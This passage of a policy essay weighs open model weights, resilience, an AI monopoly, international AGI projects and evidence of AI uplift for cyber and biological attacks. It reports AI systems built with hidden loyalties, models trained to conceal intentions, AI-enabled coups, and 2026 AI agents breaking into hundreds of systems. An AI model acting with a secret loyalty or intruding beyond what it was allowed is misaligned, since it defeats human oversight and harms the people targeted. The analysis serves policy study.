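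Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a growing danger. Suppose that each new open model doubles the number of people who can carry out a certain attack. Each release looks like a modest step, but ten releases multiply the number by about a thousand. A developer can avoid this mistake by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test also does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which are the ones that worry Thompson.

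More recent advocates of openness emphasise defenders' needs. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models. They also say that many teams can examine an open model, while outsiders may be unable to see when a closed one fails. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that benefit from cheap open models.

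Differential access could give many defenders a capable model without giving the same model to everyone. The letter's case is strongest for the defenders whom a vetting scheme would miss. The letter does not explain what to do if an open model would help attackers more than defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* raises this problem because the AI industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and said it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities.

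Even some developers of open models want stricter tests for them. The Chinese company Z.AI, which publishes its models' weights, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework argues that an open model should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can do so little after release. It includes society's resilience among the four things a developer should assess, so better defences could justify a more open release.

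### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of encryption. The United States government once argued that encryption software would help criminals hide their communications from the police. It controlled exports of the software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" through which officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually ended the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

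This history shows that a government can exaggerate a danger and underestimate what the public would lose. But encryption mainly helps defenders. A criminal can use it to hide messages but not to break into a bank, so the main harm from wide access was that the police lost some evidence. An AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders. The free flaw-finding tools are a closer precedent, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's position. The fake sexual images are a precedent against their position, because the victims could not protect themselves by using the same model.

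The technologies also differ in who can produce them, since a single programmer could write and publish encryption software but frontier AI needs enormous investment. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* describes an exchange in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, made this point. Coin Center replies that the internet needed huge investments too. That is a good answer to the claim that open systems cannot attract capital, but a government could still find it easier to control a few large developers than thousands of programmers.

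Advocates of openness often compare open models to open-source software, as the July letter does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that the comparison is misleading, partly because thousands of models without safeguards already circulate. Nobody can recall published software or a published model, but most software users want security fixes, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has a strong reason to keep the unsafe version.

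The bomb-making bill of 1995 is a more direct precedent because it concerned knowledge that helps people kill. Legislators narrowed it to cover only people who knowingly aided a crime, rather than everyone who shared such instructions.

Society could tolerate bomb-making instructions partly because a reader still needed materials and skill, and because one bomb kills a limited number of people. Both limits are weaker for biological weapons made with AI's help. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information about biological weapons is already online, and that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. They may be right about which defences to use, but the existing ones may be too weak if many more people become capable of an attack.

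### Funding and time

The most practical objection to relying on resilience is that governments seldom pay for it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives about 27 per cent of total climate finance, even though the danger has been familiar for decades. They add that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the record is poor and attribute it to how American government works. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and companies to change what they do. Decades of added procedures and ways to block decisions have made this difficult. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can act alone, and it feels fair because it burdens the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan see no concrete federal action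 even where people on both sides agree, as on transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

Their explanation weakens their proposal because it gives a reason to expect governments to keep neglecting resilience. They reply that the country must improve its ordinary policymaking anyway, or it will end up with restrictions that cost more and work less well. A strict restriction also needs a capable government, with inspectors who understand the technology and officials who can keep the rules up to date. But officials can impose a crude restriction in days, while small utilities may take years to replace their equipment.

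Markets provide too little safety, as Nielsen argues. Buterin has worked on ways to fund protective projects collectively, including schemes that let many small donors direct a shared pool of money. He acknowledges that these schemes can become popularity contests, where visible applications win support and obscure software that many others depend on gets nothing.

An Astral Codex Ten essay treats the delay as less of a concern. It argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, once one begins. Criminals would misuse open models for hacking long before they could bring down the internet, and the government would then step in. AI would also make biological attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first and lead to a ban. The essay admits that biological attacks may be too rare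 for this to work.

Suppose that two years pass between AI that helps bioterrorists slightly and AI that helps them enormously. If attempts occur at random, once every five years on average (an invented rate, like the one below), there is a 67 per cent chance that those two years pass without an attempt, and so without a warning. If AI raised the rate, as the essay suggests it might, to one attempt a year, the chance would still be about 14 per cent. Hacking is so common that a warning is almost certain.

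An attack also works as a warning only if investigators find out that AI contributed to it. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot observe how people use published weights or trace misuse to its source. A ban after a first attack would also not remove the copies of dangerous models people had already downloaded.

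## The case for a single controller, and the danger of one

Some people want one authority to hold the most dangerous capabilities from the start, so that nobody else can download or build them. The authority could be a company, a government or an international body.

The argument for a single controller starts from the worst type-1 vulnerabilities, in which one attacker can devastate civilisation, so a single leak may be enough to cause disaster. Each organisation that holds a dangerous model has its own employees, security and commercial pressures, so each adds another chance of a leak. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of a theft or leak each year. The chance that the model escapes in a given year is then 2 per cent with one holder, almost 10 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. A sole holder also has no competitor to beat,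 so it can keep a model unreleased for longer.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to doubt that one holder would be so much safer. It considers a merger of Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. A merged project would be a more valuable target, so thieves and foreign spies would try harder to break in and might start sooner. If it grew large enough, it could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. In the example above, a sole holder with a 10 per cent chance of a leak would be no safer than five holders with 2 per cent each. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to keep weights from terrorists than from China, which has more skill and would have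 a stronger motive to steal them.

### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

A monopoly on AI protects people only while attackers need the AI. Once someone publishes an easy method that uses common ingredients, the authorities have to stop the people who would use it. Bostrom argues that this would require preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

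He illustrates it with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

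Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. He expects the price of cameras, data storage and AI analysis to keep falling, though he doesn't claim that the system would cost so little today. He thinks that at $140 it might even save money by preventing so much ordinary crime.

If one country refused to police its citizens, a pandemic that started there could kill billions elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He concludes that reliable protection also requires global governance strong enough to make every state comply. By his argument, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient, even if it was not a world government or a fully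 legitimate authority.

Governments might also have to build this kind of surveillance system before they knew they needed it, because it would take years to set up and a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that having it would make oppression more likely.

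He says almost nothing about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. Among the objections he lists are that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellions, that people who knew they were always on record might stop saying anything unconventional, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit an alternative.

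An AI monopoly could do part of this policing with much less intrusion. A company that runs the only dangerous model on its own servers can look for attackers among its users without monitoring everyone else. The number of people under surveillance would increase sharply only if people outside the company obtained the capability.

### Who would hold the capability, and who would check the holder

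| Form | Who holds the most dangerous capability | Who checks the holder |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its executives and the staff they authorise | Regulators, courts, the board and employees |
| One government project | Senior officials and the head of state | The legislature, the courts and, from outside, rival states |
| An international body | Member states jointly | The other members, through votes and technical controls |
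| A joint halt with verification | Nobody, beyond the models that already exist | Inspectors from the signatory states, and intelligence agencies |

A company could gain a monopoly without anyone choosing that outcome. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to serve to each additional customer, which favours the largest developer. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead. The state could still regulate the company, but there would be no competitor with the expertise to tell regulators what the company was hiding.

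A government project would have better access to the state's security services and public money, but the government would be supervising itself. Forethought argues that with several companies, some centres of power stay independent of the president, whereas a single project would work closely with the White House. A government could reduce this concentration of power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project could abandon that policy once it was powerful, while companies in a real market have to keep selling to survive.

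The main precedent for international control is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would send inspectors, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement would face the same dispute about who gives up power first, because the leading country would have to trust an untested institution, and everyone else would have to accept inspection while the leader kept its lead.

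Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by letting the leader keep most of its power. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

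The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits, while those that continued would lose all AI-related trade.

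Forethought tentatively prefers this to a purely American project or to regulated private companies, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. In an earlier paper, it tentatively concluded that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. The two positions are compatible if the checks between countries work, since Forethought's main objection in the earlier paper was that it had seen no plan with strong enough checks.

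A joint halt would stop anyone from developing the more dangerous capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with an agreement that controls chips and bans some AI research. The agreement aims mainly to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, so a halt would not address any dangerous capability those models already had.

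Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers could still improve the algorithms. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two well-known models using less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers would also need larger experiments, which inspectors would have a better chance of detecting. Inspectors could also focus on the researchers themselves, since perhaps tens of thousands are able to advance the frontier. That advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because anyone can copy an AI system and a small one can run on an ordinary computer.

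Scher lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside companies, and software that checks a company's code for signs of banned work. Some of these measures are not ready for use, but others have precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, though no country has ever requested such a visit. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. That would slow progress a great deal, but a secret state project might account for most of the remaining effort.

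### How a small group could seize power

Few people want to kill millions, but many leaders have wanted to escape the limits on their power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A monopoly on powerful AI leaves fewer people able to do harm, but those people may be more likely to try. If ten people control the only powerful AI, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of using it to seize power, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one will.

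Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them might obey one leader without question. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. A government rushing to match a rival might deploy the robots before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

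An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that. If the army eventually bought robots from the company, those robots would serve the chief executive. Researchers have already trained models that hide their intentions, but Forethought thinks it would now be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It would become easier if AI did most of the development and few people were watching.

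The danger most relevant to restricting access is that a few people could have far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack an automated army, or to design and build weapons without human workers who might report them. They would not need to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought argues that other people could resist if everyone had equally good AI.

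Rules against terrorism could produce this imbalance. A company has good reasons to withhold its best models for hacking and weapons design from the public, and later from most of its own staff. A chief executive or president may still be able to demand full access. Outsiders might not know what the leader's AI could do, and so be unable to prepare for it.

This threat is less immediate than the number of past coups might suggest. Forethought is worried about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, and two of its main routes to a coup require armies that have already replaced many soldiers with machines. The objection is therefore weak against a company that keeps one dangerous biology model to itself for a year, but much stronger against a monopoly meant to last until somebody builds superintelligence. The holder's own AI systems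 can also cause serious incidents that nobody ordered, as happened in 2026.

### What rival states would do

A bid for monopoly could start a war even if the country making it meant no harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival powers would sabotage the AI projects of any state that seemed close to dominating the world with AI. Rivals would probably begin covertly, for example by hacking into a project to ruin its training, but if that failed they might attack data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat of sabotage would deter every great power from seeking a monopoly.

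If they are right, a national monopoly is not a stable way to contain a type-1 vulnerability. But sabotage is also risky for the saboteur, who has to find the project and may provoke retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. It also points out that the danger is real even if AI doesn't make dominance possible, because a rival only has to fear that it will.

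The United States could promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival, but Patell and Guest explain why rivals might not believe it. A government with aggressive plans would make the same promise and break it when it was strong enough. By then, penalties that look severe today, such as losing trade or reputation, might no longer matter to it. Even a sincere government could change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose an election to a less restrained one.

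Patell and Guest think complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is certain both that the United States will gain the advantage and that it wants to use it. In practice a rival would be unsure of both, so a partly credible promise might be enough to prevent an attack. The risk of an attack also depends on what the monopoly covers. China has much less reason to attack a project that only keeps pandemic-related skills from terrorists than one meant to give the United States permanent superiority.

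### When a monopoly would be worth the risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that wide access carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Setting up a monopoly prevents these catastrophes but carries a one-time 10 per cent chance of an equally bad abuse. The chance that wide access has led to a catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − 0.99^*t*, which reaches 10 per cent when *t* = ln 0.90 ÷ ln 0.99, or after about 10.5 years. The monopoly is safer only over periods longer than that.

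The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until the totals match |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 10.5 |
| Wide access carries a 0.1% yearly risk | 105 |
| Wide access carries a 5% yearly risk | 2.1 |
| The monopoly carries a 1% risk of abuse | 1 |
| The monopoly carries a 30% risk of abuse | 35 |
| Abuse is twice as bad as the catastrophe | 22 |
| Abuse is ten times as bad | Never |
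| The monopoly prevents only half of the yearly risk | 21 |
| Setting up the monopoly also carries a 5% risk of an equally bad war | 16 |
| Wide access also carries a single 4% risk of someone seizing power | 6.4 |
| Better defences halve the yearly risk of wide access every five years | Never |

In the last row, the total risk from wide access never exceeds about 7 per cent, which is below the monopoly's 10 per cent. Supporters of resilience can therefore accept that wide access is dangerous now and still reject a monopoly, provided that defences keep improving. If the yearly risk instead doubled every five years as the capability became easier to use, the monopoly would be safer within seven years.

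The monopoly also has to last long enough to be worth setting up. If rivals caught up after five years, it would have removed a 4.9 per cent chance of catastrophe while creating a 10 per cent chance of abuse.

The calculation treats abuse as a single risk at the start, which favours long monopolies. If each year brought a new risk of abuse, because leaders change and the AI keeps improving, the total risk under wide access might never catch up with the total under a monopoly. A monopoly with a 1 per cent yearly risk of abuse would never be better than wide access, even with no risk at the start. Whether the risk recurs matters at least as much as its initial size, and nobody has good evidence on either.

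People also disagree about whether the two outcomes are equally bad. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave most people alive to rebuild. Forethought fears that a ruler with loyal AI systems could stay in power indefinitely, because he would not depend on human supporters who might turn against him. Someone who cares most about lives lost in the next few decades could reasonably consider the mass deaths worse. Those more concerned with the long-term future might reject the monopoly even if it were very unlikely to produce such a ruler.

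### Ways to limit the holder's power

Most proposals try to avoid both extremes. One proposal is to have several holders, who can expose one another's abuses and resist a coup. But adding holders increases the risk of leaks. In the example, five holders are almost five times as likely as one to lose a model in a given year. The holders might also collude, or race one another and neglect safety.

A government can reduce the conflict by restricting some AI capabilities more than others. Forethought would share general research and strategy skills widely, ideally with the public, because they help people check those in power. If that were too dangerous, developers would share them with auditors, oversight bodies and the legislature. Weapons development would stay restricted under government supervision, and armies would buy AI from several independent companies. Forethought also proposes that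 international projects limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. It is uncertain whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones.

Technical controls could make the holder's promises easier to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Because rival countries might suspect a hidden back door, the chip could contain two such processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors from both sides would also watch the factories and take some finished chips apart.

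If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single tampered chip. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Their system is therefore better suited to detecting a large secret training project, which needs many chips, than to preventing the single leak that matters most for a type-1 vulnerability. Patell and Guest say the technology may take several years to develop.

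Countries can also divide authority over the AI. Forethought's plan would split the encrypted weights among the founding countries, so no single leader could start the model. But somebody has to decrypt the weights to run it, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. The shared shutdown switches are meant to deal with this problem, though they would also let one unreliable member interrupt the project.

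Patell and Guest discuss a related arrangement in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time. It would also have to give up a good deal of control under this arrangement, and Patell and Guest doubt that it would agree to this today.

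Finally, the founders could set an expiry date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project should operate under an explicitly temporary arrangement. The draft treaty for the international project would require permanent rules to replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expiry date would prevent the first members from settling the world's government in a hurry. It would also limit abuse if the risk builds up year by year, but it would do little if most of the risk comes at the start. A holder who had already seized power could also ignore the date.

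An expiry date works only if someone other than the holder can enforce it, for example because other countries hold part of the weights or control some of the chips. The treaty would also have to specify what expires. If the restriction itself ended before defences were ready, terrorists could get the capability on a date everyone knew in advance. Ending only the holder's exclusive control would avoid this, since other vetted holders could take over while the capability stayed out of general use.

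## Does AI make mass destruction cheap?

All four answers start from the premise that AI will put mass destruction within reach of many more people. Whether it will depends on what an attack requires today and which of those requirements AI reduces. An attacker needs money, knowledge, practical skill, materials and time, and has to avoid getting caught.

### The costs of an attack

| Cost | How AI could reduce it | What would remain |
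|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Models find, combine and explain published information | The attacker has to recognise wrong answers |
| Skill | Models write working code and can coach someone through laboratory work | Somebody still has to do the physical work |
| Materials | Very little, beyond help with planning | The attacker has to obtain them, and governments control some of them |
| Time | Software agents work without rest, and good advice prevents some failed attempts | Living cells and deliveries take as long as they take |
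| Risk of being caught | A plot may need fewer accomplices and fewer tests | Purchases leave traces, and so do requests to a model on a company's servers |

The clearest evidence is that AI makes the knowledge needed for an attack easier to get. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which works for the United States Congress, tested four leading chatbots and got workable plans for terrorist attacks from all four. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, analysts worry that chatbots help people combine scattered public information into a coherent plan and check whether it is feasible. But experts it cites say that a biological weapon still requires specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on experiments.

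An attacker has to overcome all of these obstacles, so removing one may achieve little. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of working out what to do, a 5 per cent chance of managing the practical work, a 30 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding arrest. If these chances are independent, about one attempt in 1,300 succeeds. A model that raised the first chance to 90 per cent would make success nine times as likely. If it also raised the chance of managing the practical work to 50 per cent, success would be ninety times as likely as without the model.

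Better explanations alone could raise this attacker's chance of success at most tenfold, because no chance can exceed 100 per cent. AI becomes much more dangerous when it lowers several barriers at once. More people might also try if they had a better chance of succeeding.

### A thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars

AI might also make it cheaper to discover new ways of causing harm. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain the economics in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. All three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

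Generous and colleagues' main example is the search for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could break codes. They imagine half a dozen experts, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year. The salaries come to $1.44 million, and Generous and colleagues put the price of one long-shot idea at perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 a thousand, each candidate costs 30 cents, and a million dollars pays for more than three million of them. AI agents would therefore be the cheaper way to search even if each candidate were a million times less likely to work than the experts' idea.

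These are rough estimates, and Generous and colleagues report no experiment behind them. They also limit the argument to well-defined problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, a computer can quickly test a factoring method on a number whose factors are already known. But if every check takes a laboratory experiment, testing a thousand ideas is expensive even when the ideas are easy to generate.

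The expected cost of one success is (g + c) ÷ p, where g is the cost of generating a candidate, c is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it works. The table uses invented success rates of 1 in 100,000 for machine candidates and 1 in 100 for the experts' ideas.

| Cost of one check | Cost per success with machine candidates | Cost per success with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $31,000 | $100 million |
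| $1,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100,000 | $10 billion | $110 million |

When checking is nearly free, AI is about 3,000 times cheaper than the experts. At $1,000 a check the two methods cost the same, and at $100,000 the experts are about 90 times cheaper because they waste fewer experiments. AI could regain the advantage if it chose better candidates or if an accurate simulation replaced most of the experiments.

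Checking whether a weapon works costs a terrorist money and is also risky, since a test can fail visibly, injure the people who run it or attract the police. A state, by contrast, can test a weapon on its own land. Easier search also favours whoever has the most computing power, and Generous and colleagues worry a good deal about rival states that run AI agents on supercomputers.

They also discuss small groups, under the name "extreme democratization", and conclude that nobody has found a satisfactory response. They doubt that governments will pay for civil defence against threats that may never appear, and they call safeguards on models brittle. Keeping would-be attackers from getting help from AI seems impossible to them at the moment, because open models are not far behind the best closed ones and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

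They are more cautious about the danger than in their verdict on the remedies. They write that AI does not so far appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten society's survival, though they add that this may only reflect the current state of the technology. They recommend a large new AI facility for the national laboratories, so their employer would gain if the government accepted their account of the threat.

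### Attacks on a simulated network

Computer attacks meet the condition that results be easy to check unusually well, since an attacker can often test a method on a private copy of the software. They also require few materials. If AI is making any kind of destruction cheap, the change should therefore appear first in computer attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models on two simulated networks. The first, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station or factory. The table combines UK AISI's first results for each model with the later ones in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

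| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 later | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

UK AISI reported that the first version of Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. The more important change is from no complete attacks to several, without a human expert directing the model.

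UK AISI also gives models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, and estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. The institute limits how much text a model may process on these tasks so that it can compare results over time, but the results therefore understate what the models can do.

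The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts inside the network, so it does not have to break in. Nobody monitors the network, no security software blocks the model, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* concludes that the models can clearly attack poorly protected networks, but that their performance against well-defended ones is an open question.

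Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents built by four large American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and public bodies in the United States and Australia. These break-ins partly answer the question, because whatever defences the networks had did not always stop the agents.

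Mass destruction requires far more than breaking into a network. Someone who wants to cripple a country's power supply has to get into many separate systems and cause damage that engineers cannot quickly reverse, all before the operators react. UK AISI's tests, which measure part of the first step, show that AI has sharply reduced the skill and time needed to attack a weakly defended network. That is enough to threaten a small hospital or water company. Nobody has published comparable evidence about causing a lasting national blackout.

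### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, by contrast, checking an idea takes physical work with living material, which a model cannot do through a computer alone. Its effect therefore depends on how much it can help a person who does that work.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research on this question as young, often speculative, and limited in its methods. Most studies had asked people to plan on paper or tested models on written questions. Models do well on such questions, but their scores depend on how realistic the task is. *LABBench2* (2026) tests several frontier models on an older set of biology research questions and a new, more realistic set, in which a model has to write its own answers and find information in documents. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower on the new set, depending on the model.

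*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more direct test. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

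The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were assigned to a group.

The researchers had chosen completion of the three central tasks in advance as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

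The AI group did better on other measures. Its members succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

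Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under their model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies between making success about a quarter less likely and making it 2.62 times as likely. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the primary endpoint.

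The estimate is evidence against the strongest fears about the models of mid-2025. Even the top of the interval is far smaller than the increase of several orders of magnitude that would transform the danger in Bostrom's arithmetic. But the result is also consistent with the worry that many small improvements will add up.

The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. A terrorist would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials without arousing suspicion, work with something dangerous, and then produce and spread it. But a terrorist could also take longer than eight weeks, ask colleagues for help, or start with a biology degree. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the two groups, but they are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed. The trial also did not include a small team with training, which in Bostrom's examples can be dangerous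 enough. Such a team might benefit from AI either more or less than novices do.

The reasons people failed help predict what newer models will do. In the genetic design task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models may stop making these mistakes, and may have done so already. Other difficulties were physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because they needed to watch someone perform a procedure. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

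Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Developers run their own tests and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' interval, which includes both no help and a substantial increase, shows why a company might take this precaution against an unproven risk. Developers have also had reason to play down the danger. GNET reports that when journalists published alarming conversations with chatbots, developers replied that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

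### Money without success

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had much of what AI cannot supply, including money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It turned to chemical weapons, and even its attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than the cult wanted.

A sceptic can conclude that money, formal education and a chatbot's advice are all poor substitutes for practical skill, and Hong and colleagues' results give this view some support. But the cult may have lacked help that a good model provides, such as explaining why an experiment went wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a warning from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could speed up terrorists' acquisition of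 biological agents. AI would have helped the cult a great deal if its main problem was diagnosing failures, but much less if the problem was careless work, haste or bad management.

The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that chemical and biological attacks are so complex that security services should notice the planning. It adds that AI will help them, for example by flagging unusual travel and purchases. Yet Aum Shinrikyo ran large weapons programmes for years, and the police did not raid its main sites until two days after the subway attack. Security services have improved since then, but if AI reduces the number of people and failed tests a plot requires, they will have less to notice.

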